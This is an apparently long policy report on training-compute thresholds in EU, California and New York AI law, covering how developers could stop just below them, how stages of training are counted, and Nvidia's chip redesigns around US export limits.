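A developer planning to train slightly past a threshold has good reason to stop just below it, because training slightly less would sacrifice almost no capability. However, no AI developer is known to have done this to escape a law. The industry's clearest case of designing a product to fit under a limit involves chips.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4% below the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which triggers the duties for models with systemic risk. Like the merchant who wanted 1,300 tonnes of fertiliser, the developer has to decide how much the last trillion tokens are worth.

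Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula in 2022 that gives a rough answer. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next token in text it has not seen:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

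| Plan | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8450 |
| 100 billion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8464 |
| 300 billion parameters, 57 trillion tokens | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7987 |

Dropping the last trillion tokens raises the loss by less than 0.1 per cent. Training the model in the middle row instead of the one in the bottom row would raise it by about 34 times as much. DeepMind fitted the formula to much smaller models, and loss is only loosely related to what a model can do for its users, so the ratio is more reliable than the exact loss figures.

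Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, giving up the last trillion tokens puts a developer about 16 days behind the trend, while cutting compute to a tenth puts it about 20 months behind.

The smaller cut also saves money. Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* puts the cost of 10^25 operations at up to about $10 million. At that price, training on a trillion fewer tokens would save this developer about $600,000 in computing.

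The developer couldn't keep the whole 4% margin for safety, though, because European law also counts the compute used in later stages of training. Ending the main run at 16 trillion tokens would leave only 4 × 10^23 FLOP for those stages. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, which would fit, but the largest case they knew of took about 14%. To leave room for that much, the developer would have to end the main run at about 14.6 trillion tokens, which would still raise the predicted loss by only 0.2%. But the later stages have grown since Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, notes that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on extra training in reasoning, both of which can use a lot of compute. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has to plan for these uses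 before the main run ends.

### Who is near the thresholds?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 had probably used less, but couldn't rule out that they had reached that amount. The table shows where some of the better-known models fall. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is calculated from its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

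| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | 1.1 × 10^24 | About a ninth |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | About a third |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.74 × 10^24 | 33% below |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 21% below |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10% above |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10% above |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly 4 times |
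| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times |

Developers just behind the leaders probably have the most reason to think about the European threshold in 2026. Examples are national projects and mid-sized companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a model. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model of this kind, with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It was not just below the threshold, since it would have needed about 7 trillion more tokens to reach it, but a successor twice the size would cross it.

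Different models are candidates for having stopped short of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 used 5 × 10^25, but called both figures speculative. If they are roughly right, the leading laboratories' largest models passed 10^26 in 2025, and their mid-sized models would have reached it with twice as much training compute.

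A laboratory that already has a larger model above the threshold has less to gain from stopping short than a newcomer, because it has written a safety framework and hired people to run it. Keeping a mid-sized model below 10^26 would spare it only the duties that come with each new model, such as California's transparency report, while a newcomer that stayed below the threshold would avoid all the duties.

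More developers will soon be in the newcomer's position. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A separate 2025 forecast, based on Epoch AI's data, projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Reaching the low end from 33 models in mid-2025 would take about 20 new models a year, and reaching the high end would take about 78. The mid-2025 count is too early to test this forecast, and the 22 unresolved models could raise that count to 55.

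Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. In early 2025, a Commission spokesman told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably already above the threshold. He added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a frontier model with less compute, and that the threshold should change over time.

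### What would a developer save?

Good official estimates of the cost of compliance are hard to find. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act has no figure for the duties on general-purpose models, because legislators added them later.

The US Commerce Department did estimate the cost of a lighter duty. In 2024 it proposed a rule, never completed, that would have required regular reports to the government from developers using more than 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. It expected that at most 15 companies would have to report and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year doing so. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $750,000 a year, or an average of at least $50,000 per company.

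Besides reporting, the European rules require developers to test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. Relative to their computing bills, this would cost developers with smaller training runs the most. As an invented example, the work might take ten specialists at $200,000 a year each. By Clark's estimates, that $2 million is about a fifth of the computing bill for a run at 10^25 and about 2% of the bill at 10^26.

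Clark's prices are from 2024, but a more recent project gives a similar result. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training an existing one. The final run used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost less than $450,000. At the same price per operation, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $9.8 million.

The same project shows why the computing bill is a poor basis for judging the burden of compliance. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million in all, mostly on research, engineering and experiments that it can use again. Compliance costs of $2 million would be 5% of that total. That amount is still worth saving if a company only has to give up a trillion tokens of training, but it is too small to determine what kind of model the company builds.

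Stopping short may save a company less than it seems to. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company that crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company has trained on the extra tokens and only had to make its case. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities, so stopping at 9.6 × 10^24 does not guarantee an exemption.

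A company must give notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model would therefore have to choose between 16 and 17 trillion tokens at the planning stage, because a firm plan to use 17 trillion already requires notice. This makes it harder to avoid the threshold lawfully at the last minute, although nobody outside the company would normally see the earlier plan.

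Until recently, developers risked little by breaking the European rules. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. A developer that started planning a smaller model that day might not have released it yet.

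### The dispute over gaming

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that compute thresholds could lead developers to game the number instead of dealing with risks. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then ran the company's research laboratory. Sandra Wachter, a scholar of technology law at Oxford, has raised a similar concern about the European threshold.

Cohere's case rests on the weak link between compute and what a model can do. Developers can improve a model with little compute by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it on instructions, or letting it look things up. One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, which performed worse than the much smaller Llama-3 8B. That example compares parameters, but Llama-3 8B also used only about a fifth of the compute. It took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24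 FLOP for 3.5 trillion.

If that is normal, a developer can accept a limit on compute and work on data and fine-tuning instead. The law would then cover a large model but miss a smaller one that performs better.

Cohere builds and sells AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, though it isn't obvious which rules would benefit it. A high threshold exempts smaller developers and burdens their largest rivals, which should suit Cohere, but a growing company would eventually reach a fixed threshold. Cohere's primer suggests keeping thresholds but adjusting them over time, adding other measures and defining more clearly how to count operations. It also states that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. This was reasonable for 10^26 operations in July 2024, but wrong for 10^25. The start-up Inflection had already announced a model trained with that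 amount, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice as much.

Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. They grant that the same capability needs less compute each year as methods improve, but they regard this as gradual technical progress that would happen with or without the law, not as a way to evade the law. They criticise Hooker for overlooking that a threshold is meant only as a first filter, and that tests of the model itself then determine which precautions it needs.

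Both sides are right, but about different developers. Heim and Koessler's argument holds for a company that wants to use 10^26 FLOP and would have to give up nine-tenths of it to avoid European duties. It fails for a company that wants 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which could avoid the duties by giving up about 2% of its compute and still get a model about as risky as the one it planned. Llama-3 8B came out later than Falcon and its developer trained it differently, so Cohere's comparison of the two shows how fast methods improve, not that a developer can cut its own compute by four-fifths at a given moment and lose nothing.

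*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, addresses a different worry, that a company might hide a large training run. It calls this "vanishingly unlikely" because the company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to a government, with a good chance of being caught. The argument is persuasive about hiding, but it doesn't apply to stopping just below a threshold, which a company can do without lying or keeping anything secret.

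The article's more useful idea is to set the threshold in the gap between one wave of leading models and the next, where few developers would be planning a training run slightly above it. Smaller companies fill that gap as they catch up. The European threshold was near the top of the range when legislators chose it in 2023, but by 2025 there were second-rank models on both sides of it.

Transformer also points out that critics of compute thresholds need a replacement. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would cost small companies far more than a threshold does, and the number of users, another possible criterion, is known only after release. These are reasons to keep compute as a first filter even if a few developers stop short of the threshold.

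### What have developers disclosed?

The French warehouse operator that capped its aerosols at 495 tonnes told the authorities that it meant to stay below a threshold. No AI developer is known to have said, whether in a technical report, an email or an investor presentation, that it shortened a training run to avoid the European or American duties.

*Thomson* comes closest to an example, since it mentions the European threshold. Chen and colleagues note that the model's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is well below 10^25, so it does not fall into the systemic-risk tier. This shows that the developers checked the law, but it does not show that the law shaped the model. The threshold is about 22 times the compute they used, which is too large a gap for a deliberate attempt to stay just below it. They say they trained so little because they wanted an organisation of ordinary means to be able to own and control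 a strong model, and because they never had more than 368 chips available.

Their figure covers only their own training, which started from Qwen3.5-397B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released. Including Alibaba's training would probably not change the result. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so Alibaba would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. It reported training the previous generation on about 36 trillion.

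The project also matters to the dispute because a company that needs a strong model for professional work can now get one with a small fraction of the threshold amount, so it has no large run to stop early. On the developers' own set of tests, the finished model averaged 78.5, against 73.0 for the model they started from and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, the set leans towards legal and tax work, which was their target, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

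Some other developers have published figures closer to the threshold. Epoch AI records that Meta reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for Movie Gen, a model that generates video. Like the 9,500-pound ammonia system, Movie Gen falls just below a threshold, but Meta was not trying to keep clear of the systemic-risk rules, since it had also trained and published Llama 3.1 405B at nearly four times the threshold. A more ordinary explanation is that its team had the chips and data to train a video model of that size.

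Common design choices also explain the size of Apertus, which is at two-thirds of the threshold and could attract suspicion too. Meta used the same 70 billion parameters and about the same 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and Alibaba has used a similar number of parameters. Developers copy each other's recipes, so a popular recipe will produce a cluster of models at whatever amount of compute it requires. Hog farms with two standard barns clustered at 2,400 animals for a similar reason.

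### Could the data reveal bunching?

Nobody seems to have published a statistical test for bunching at either compute threshold, but Epoch AI's list allows a crude first check. If developers were avoiding 10^25 FLOP, there should be few models just above it. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so there is no sign of a gap just above the threshold.

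That is weak evidence against avoidance. The list dates from mid-2025, before the European duties began, so crossing the threshold had no immediate legal consequences for any model on it. Several of the six came from companies in China and Saudi Arabia that may not have been considering European law.

The estimates are also too rough to reveal a cut as small as the 6% that the developer in the opening example needed. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its test scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

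Even a developer's statement about compute may not settle whether a model is below the threshold. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, or 16% below the threshold. But Inflection-2.5 did better on tests than Inflection-2, which had used 1.0 × 10^25, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much and listed it at exactly 10^25. This sensible assumption moved the model across the legal threshold.

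The small number of models also makes avoidance hard to detect. Suppose that twelve models fall close to the threshold and that, without avoidance, each is equally likely to be above or below it. If eight are below, avoidance might be the cause, but chance alone would put eight or more below about one time in five. At least ten would have to be below before chance became an unlikely explanation, because chance would produce that result only about one time in fifty.

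Missing models could distort the count in either direction. Of the 70 notable base models that Epoch AI recorded for 2023, 26 had no known compute figure. Epoch AI also favours models that are famous, widely used or expensive. It knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for the main dataset. A company that stops at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid attention is unlikely to publish the figure, and Epoch AI may leave out its model if it attracts little notice. Either gap would hide an excess of models just below the threshold.

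Developers could also misreport their compute, just as the French firms that claimed 49 employees could misreport their headcount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's rules nor the former American order set up an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. A dishonest developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore publish the same figure as an honest one that used 9.6 × 10^24.

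Better training methods reduce the compute a model needs, which creates a problem that chemical stocks do not have. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that would need 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 9.6 × 10^24 about three weeks later. A developer could therefore fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold by adopting a better method, and the record would look the same as if it had cut compute to avoid regulation. In a little more than two years, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would also fall below the threshold.

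A better test would compare the same developer's plans before and after a law took effect. Another would look, as the hog study did, for a break that appears only under the new rules, here at 10^25 after August 2025 and only among companies that sell in Europe. Either test would need exact figures for dozens of models, and companies mostly keep those figures private.

### The chips that Nvidia redesigned

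Nobody has shown that an AI developer kept a training run just below a regulatory threshold, but Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has openly done so with hardware. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

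Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate was exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a transfer rate of 400. Nvidia said publicly that the new chip met the government's test for reduced export control and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later did the same with the more powerful H100, whose Chinese version was the H800.

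| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The first limits achieved little on their own. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, yet the chip needed no licence because its transfer rate was low enough. A lower transfer rate slows training when thousands of chips work together, but engineers can partly make up for it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

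In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the transfer rate from the test. A processing score of 4,800 alone now required a licence, which covered both the A800 and the H800. The department also set lower limits for chips that packed a lot of processing into a small area, so that companies couldn't avoid the rule by selling several smaller chips in place of a large one. One of the new limits on the processing score was 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, or 1.3% less.

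Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still allowed AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. The government took longer to control Nvidia's H20. It told the company in April 2025 that the chip also needed a licence, regardless of its score, and began granting the licences in August.

Nvidia's chip redesigns are better evidence of avoidance than anything available for training compute. The company published its chips' specifications, said which test the A800 met, and changed the product soon after US export rules changed. It redesigned its chips again when the government moved the limits, which makes coincidence unlikely.

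The case doesn't show that AI developers treat training runs in the same way, because Nvidia had far more to lose. Before the 2022 limits took effect, it warned investors that an earlier licence requirement could cost it about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter. The developer in the opening example would avoid perhaps a few million dollars a year in compliance costs. Nvidia could also reduce transfer speed and keep all of the processing power, while a developer facing a compute threshold can only cut compute. But a 6% cut in compute matters little, so a developer planning a run just above 10^25 FLOP could stop short and give up even less than Nvidia did.

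## What stops an AI developer from splitting or undercounting training?

AI laws add up the compute from every stage of training a model, so splitting the work into several runs does not lower the total. In the European Union, a model trained in five stages of 3 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold of 10^25. The rules are less settled for work done alongside training, such as generating training data, and for models that several companies train in turn.

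Lawmakers had no standard measure of training compute to adopt. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The total that counts under the law can therefore be higher than the figure listed for the model in a public database.

### Which stages count?

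The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

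The Commission also treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, whatever the developer later does to it, even after release. Renaming a fine-tuned version doesn't restart the count. A court might take a narrower view of work after release, because the recital refers to improving a model "prior to deployment".

If a developer merges several models or starts from existing parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts too. The total for FlexOlmo, which combines separately trained specialist models, would include the compute used to train its base model and every specialist.

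Synthetic data is data that an AI model generates for use in training. If it isn't public, the developer must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any data it discarded. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those 10. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data.

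The guidelines exclude several other kinds of work:

- tests that only measure what the model can do;
- research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something;
- training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during later training;
- training a teacher model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one's outputs;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

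California's rule is shorter. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers.) New York uses nearly the same wording in the amended RAISE Act. Neither state mentions synthetic data or teacher models. But both definitions introduce their lists with "includes", so the lists may not be complete, and a regulator could argue that generating training data is part of training.

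### One project under two counts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, half a trillion of which are synthetic. To get the synthetic tokens, the developer generated 2.5 trillion tokens with an older 200-billion-parameter model and kept the best fifth. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so this step used about 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP.

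All the figures in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Compute used | EU count | California count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Writing the private synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Further training after release | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Training the older model that wrote the data | 6.0 | 0 | Probably 0 |
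| Failed experiments and a reward model | 0.8 | 0 | Probably 0 |
| Total | 17.5 | 10.7 | 9.7, or 10.7 with the synthetic data |

The EU total is 1.07 × 10^25, so the model is over the threshold. If the developer had to count only the fifth of the text that it kept, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold.

Under California's law, the model is far below the 10^26 threshold whether or not the synthetic data is counted. But if every figure were ten times larger, the California total would be 9.7 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.07 × 10^26 with it. The law would then apply only if the synthetic data counted, and its text is unclear on that point.

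Developers can also check such figures by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 4,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 8.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the 8.4 × 10^24 in the table. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so using less precise numbers doesn't reduce the total.

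The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 9.6 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that really used 1.25 × 10^25. This margin applies to the estimate, not to the Act's threshold. The guidelines don't specify what happens if a careful estimate puts a model below the threshold when it was actually above, but the Commission expects the developer to document its assumptions and keep tracking its compute.

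### Who counts as one developer?

The EU counts training compute per model, regardless of who did the training. The duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A company that hires a contractor to train its model is therefore the provider, and the contractor's compute counts toward the model's total. When a consortium releases a model, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it may choose the whole consortium instead.

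New York's law depends more on who did the training. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. The law therefore covers a developer that has used only 3 × 10^25 operations of a planned 1.2 × 10^26. A "person" can be a joint venture or a group "acting in concert", so two companies that agree to train one model together would probably count as one developer.

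New York combines the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control one another or have a common owner, to decide whether a developer is "large". A laboratory that earns $50 million a year is therefore large if its parent company earns $2 billion. The definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates, so if two subsidiaries of one company each trained the same model for a time, the state would probably have to show that they acted in concert. OSHA's rule for chemical sites, by contrast, explicitly mentions groups of affiliated employers.

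A company can also modify another company's model without any agreement between them. Under the EU guidelines, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Thomson Reuters probably used about an eighth when it trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B further, assuming that Alibaba used as many tokens as for its previous generation of models. Even a company above the one-third level mainly has to document its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the company also takes on the heavier duties.

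The American laws are less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The status of a company that trains someone else's model further is less clear. The original run and the later training may together exceed 10^26 operations, which would make the result a frontier model, even if neither company used that much itself. *More on SB 53* raises a related problem in California, where a "substantially modified" frontier model needs a new transparency report. The law plainly covers changes by the original developer, but is unclear about changes by an unaffiliated company.

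### What if the total stays below the threshold?

In the EU, a compute total above 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

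The heavier duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

This power works best against a model unusually good for its compute, perhaps because it was distilled from a much larger model. It is less useful against an ordinary model whose training stops at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission says the standard for "high-impact" rises as the best models improve, and the leading laboratories had probably trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2025. An ordinary model just below 10^25 would be unlikely to match those models, so the Commission would have to rely on the model's impact rather than its capabilities.

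Seveso has no comparable test of what a particular stock could do, even if the site is next to a school.

The Commission also needs to know that a model exists, and a lower European threshold provides some of this information. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Unless the model has a genuinely free and open licence and poses no systemic risk, they must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office, part of the Commission, can ask to see. The developer of a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has some duties but need not notify anyone.

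Developers should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run starts. In the invented project, the work planned before release comes to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would have two weeks from that estimate to notify the Commission. The developer must report the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because extra fine-tuning or a later update could push it over.

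If a developer crosses the threshold without notifying the European Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer. The duties apply from the moment the model qualified, even if the Commission designates it later. A developer that notifies but disputes the systemic risk bears the burden of proof and must meet the duties while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

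California has no power of this kind. According to a September 2025 State Assembly analysis, legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53 and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. New York's amended law lets a state office write implementing rules, which might settle how to count synthetic data, but the law has no procedure for designating a model below 10^26.

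### What earlier bills tried to cover

Legislators in both states had considered wider definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, first used a test based on performance as well as compute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early draft that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and some trained with less. A May 2024 version covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

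That test would have caught more efficient models as methods improved. But a developer would have had to predict its model's performance before training. And because the benchmark would have stayed fixed at 2024 levels, by 2026 the test might have covered many small models that nobody considers advanced.

The final bill dropped the performance test and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. At the price Thomson Reuters paid, 10^26 operations would cost about $98 million, so the cost test would have exempted models just above the compute threshold, and larger ones as computing got cheaper.

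SB 1047 also had a separate rule for companies that trained a covered model further. In one draft, according to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model stopped counting as a derivative of the original once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original compute. The final version instead set a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This rule applied only if the starting model was already over the threshold, so fine-tuning that took a model from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations apparently would not have counted. SB 53 closed that gap by adding later training to the original run.

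New York tried to address distillation in its RAISE bill. An early print from the New York State Senate treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did so only if the distilled model's computing cost was at least $5 million. At Thomson Reuters' price, $5 million would buy about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold.

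The clause applied only to "large" developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. It would have covered a leading laboratory's smaller models, but not those of a start-up that spent $6 million training models on a laboratory's outputs. The smaller model also had to have capabilities similar to the larger one's, and the bill did not specify how similar.

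The governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amendment replaced New York's definition of a covered model with California's. This change removed the distillation clause.

| Earlier provision | What is in the law now |
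|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (SB 1047 and RAISE) | Kept in both states |
| Computing cost above $100 million (SB 1047 and RAISE) | Dropped; revenue above $500 million now triggers the heavier duties |
| Separate amount for fine-tuning a covered model (SB 1047) | Replaced by a single total that includes later training |
| Performance equal to a 10^26 model (early SB 1047) | Dropped |
| State agency could change the threshold from 2027 (early SB 1047) | California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations |
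| Distilled models costing over $5 million (RAISE) | Dropped |
| Groups "acting in concert" count as one person (RAISE) | Kept in New York |

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Seven principles for counting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much broader count than any of these laws uses. They propose seven principles:

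1. Count all the computing and technical costs that went into developing the model, including side work and abandoned attempts.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor could check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
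7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The hypothetical project would total 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP under the first principle, 64% more than the European total. Most of the difference comes from counting the older model that wrote the synthetic data. Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show why teacher models matter. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from.

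Counting a teacher model's compute in full, though, could push a small model over the threshold even if it had learned only one narrow skill from the teacher. A laboratory may also use one teacher for ten smaller models, and the teacher's compute would then be added to all ten. The European approach ignores the teacher's training and leaves the Commission to designate the student if it turns out to be exceptional. That is easier to calculate but depends on someone noticing the student.

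Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Companies with a contract to build a model together would have to add up their work, even if they passed an openly released model from one to another between stages. The paper leaves crowdsourced and other dispersed training to more detailed standards.

The second principle needs an exception for a developer's own releases. Otherwise, a company could publish a partly trained model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released shortly before the new project began, for example within six months. The European rule is stricter for models, because it counts the compute used to produce existing parameters, however old they are. It is looser for synthetic data, because the guidelines exclude public data without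 specifying whether it matters who published it.

The third principle would remove a disincentive to safety work in the European count. The EU excludes tests but counts any training that changes the model's parameters, including training it to refuse criminal requests. A developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold by making its model safer. But much safety training also makes a model more useful, so Casper and colleagues would require a justification for excluding it that an auditor could examine.

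SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, while Casper and colleagues would regulate a model that exceeds either. They point out that data from people can be expensive but uses no compute, whereas machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Separate thresholds would cover both kinds of project, but they would also subject more developers to regulation.

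The paper is also a reply to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, which recommended leaving repeated calculations and discarded branches of development out of the count. Neither side is neutral. The companies have an interest in a lower count, and Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funded his two co-authors. The Commission took a position between the two, excluding repeated calculations and failed experiments, as the industry wanted, but including discarded synthetic data.

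### Should some techniques lower the threshold?

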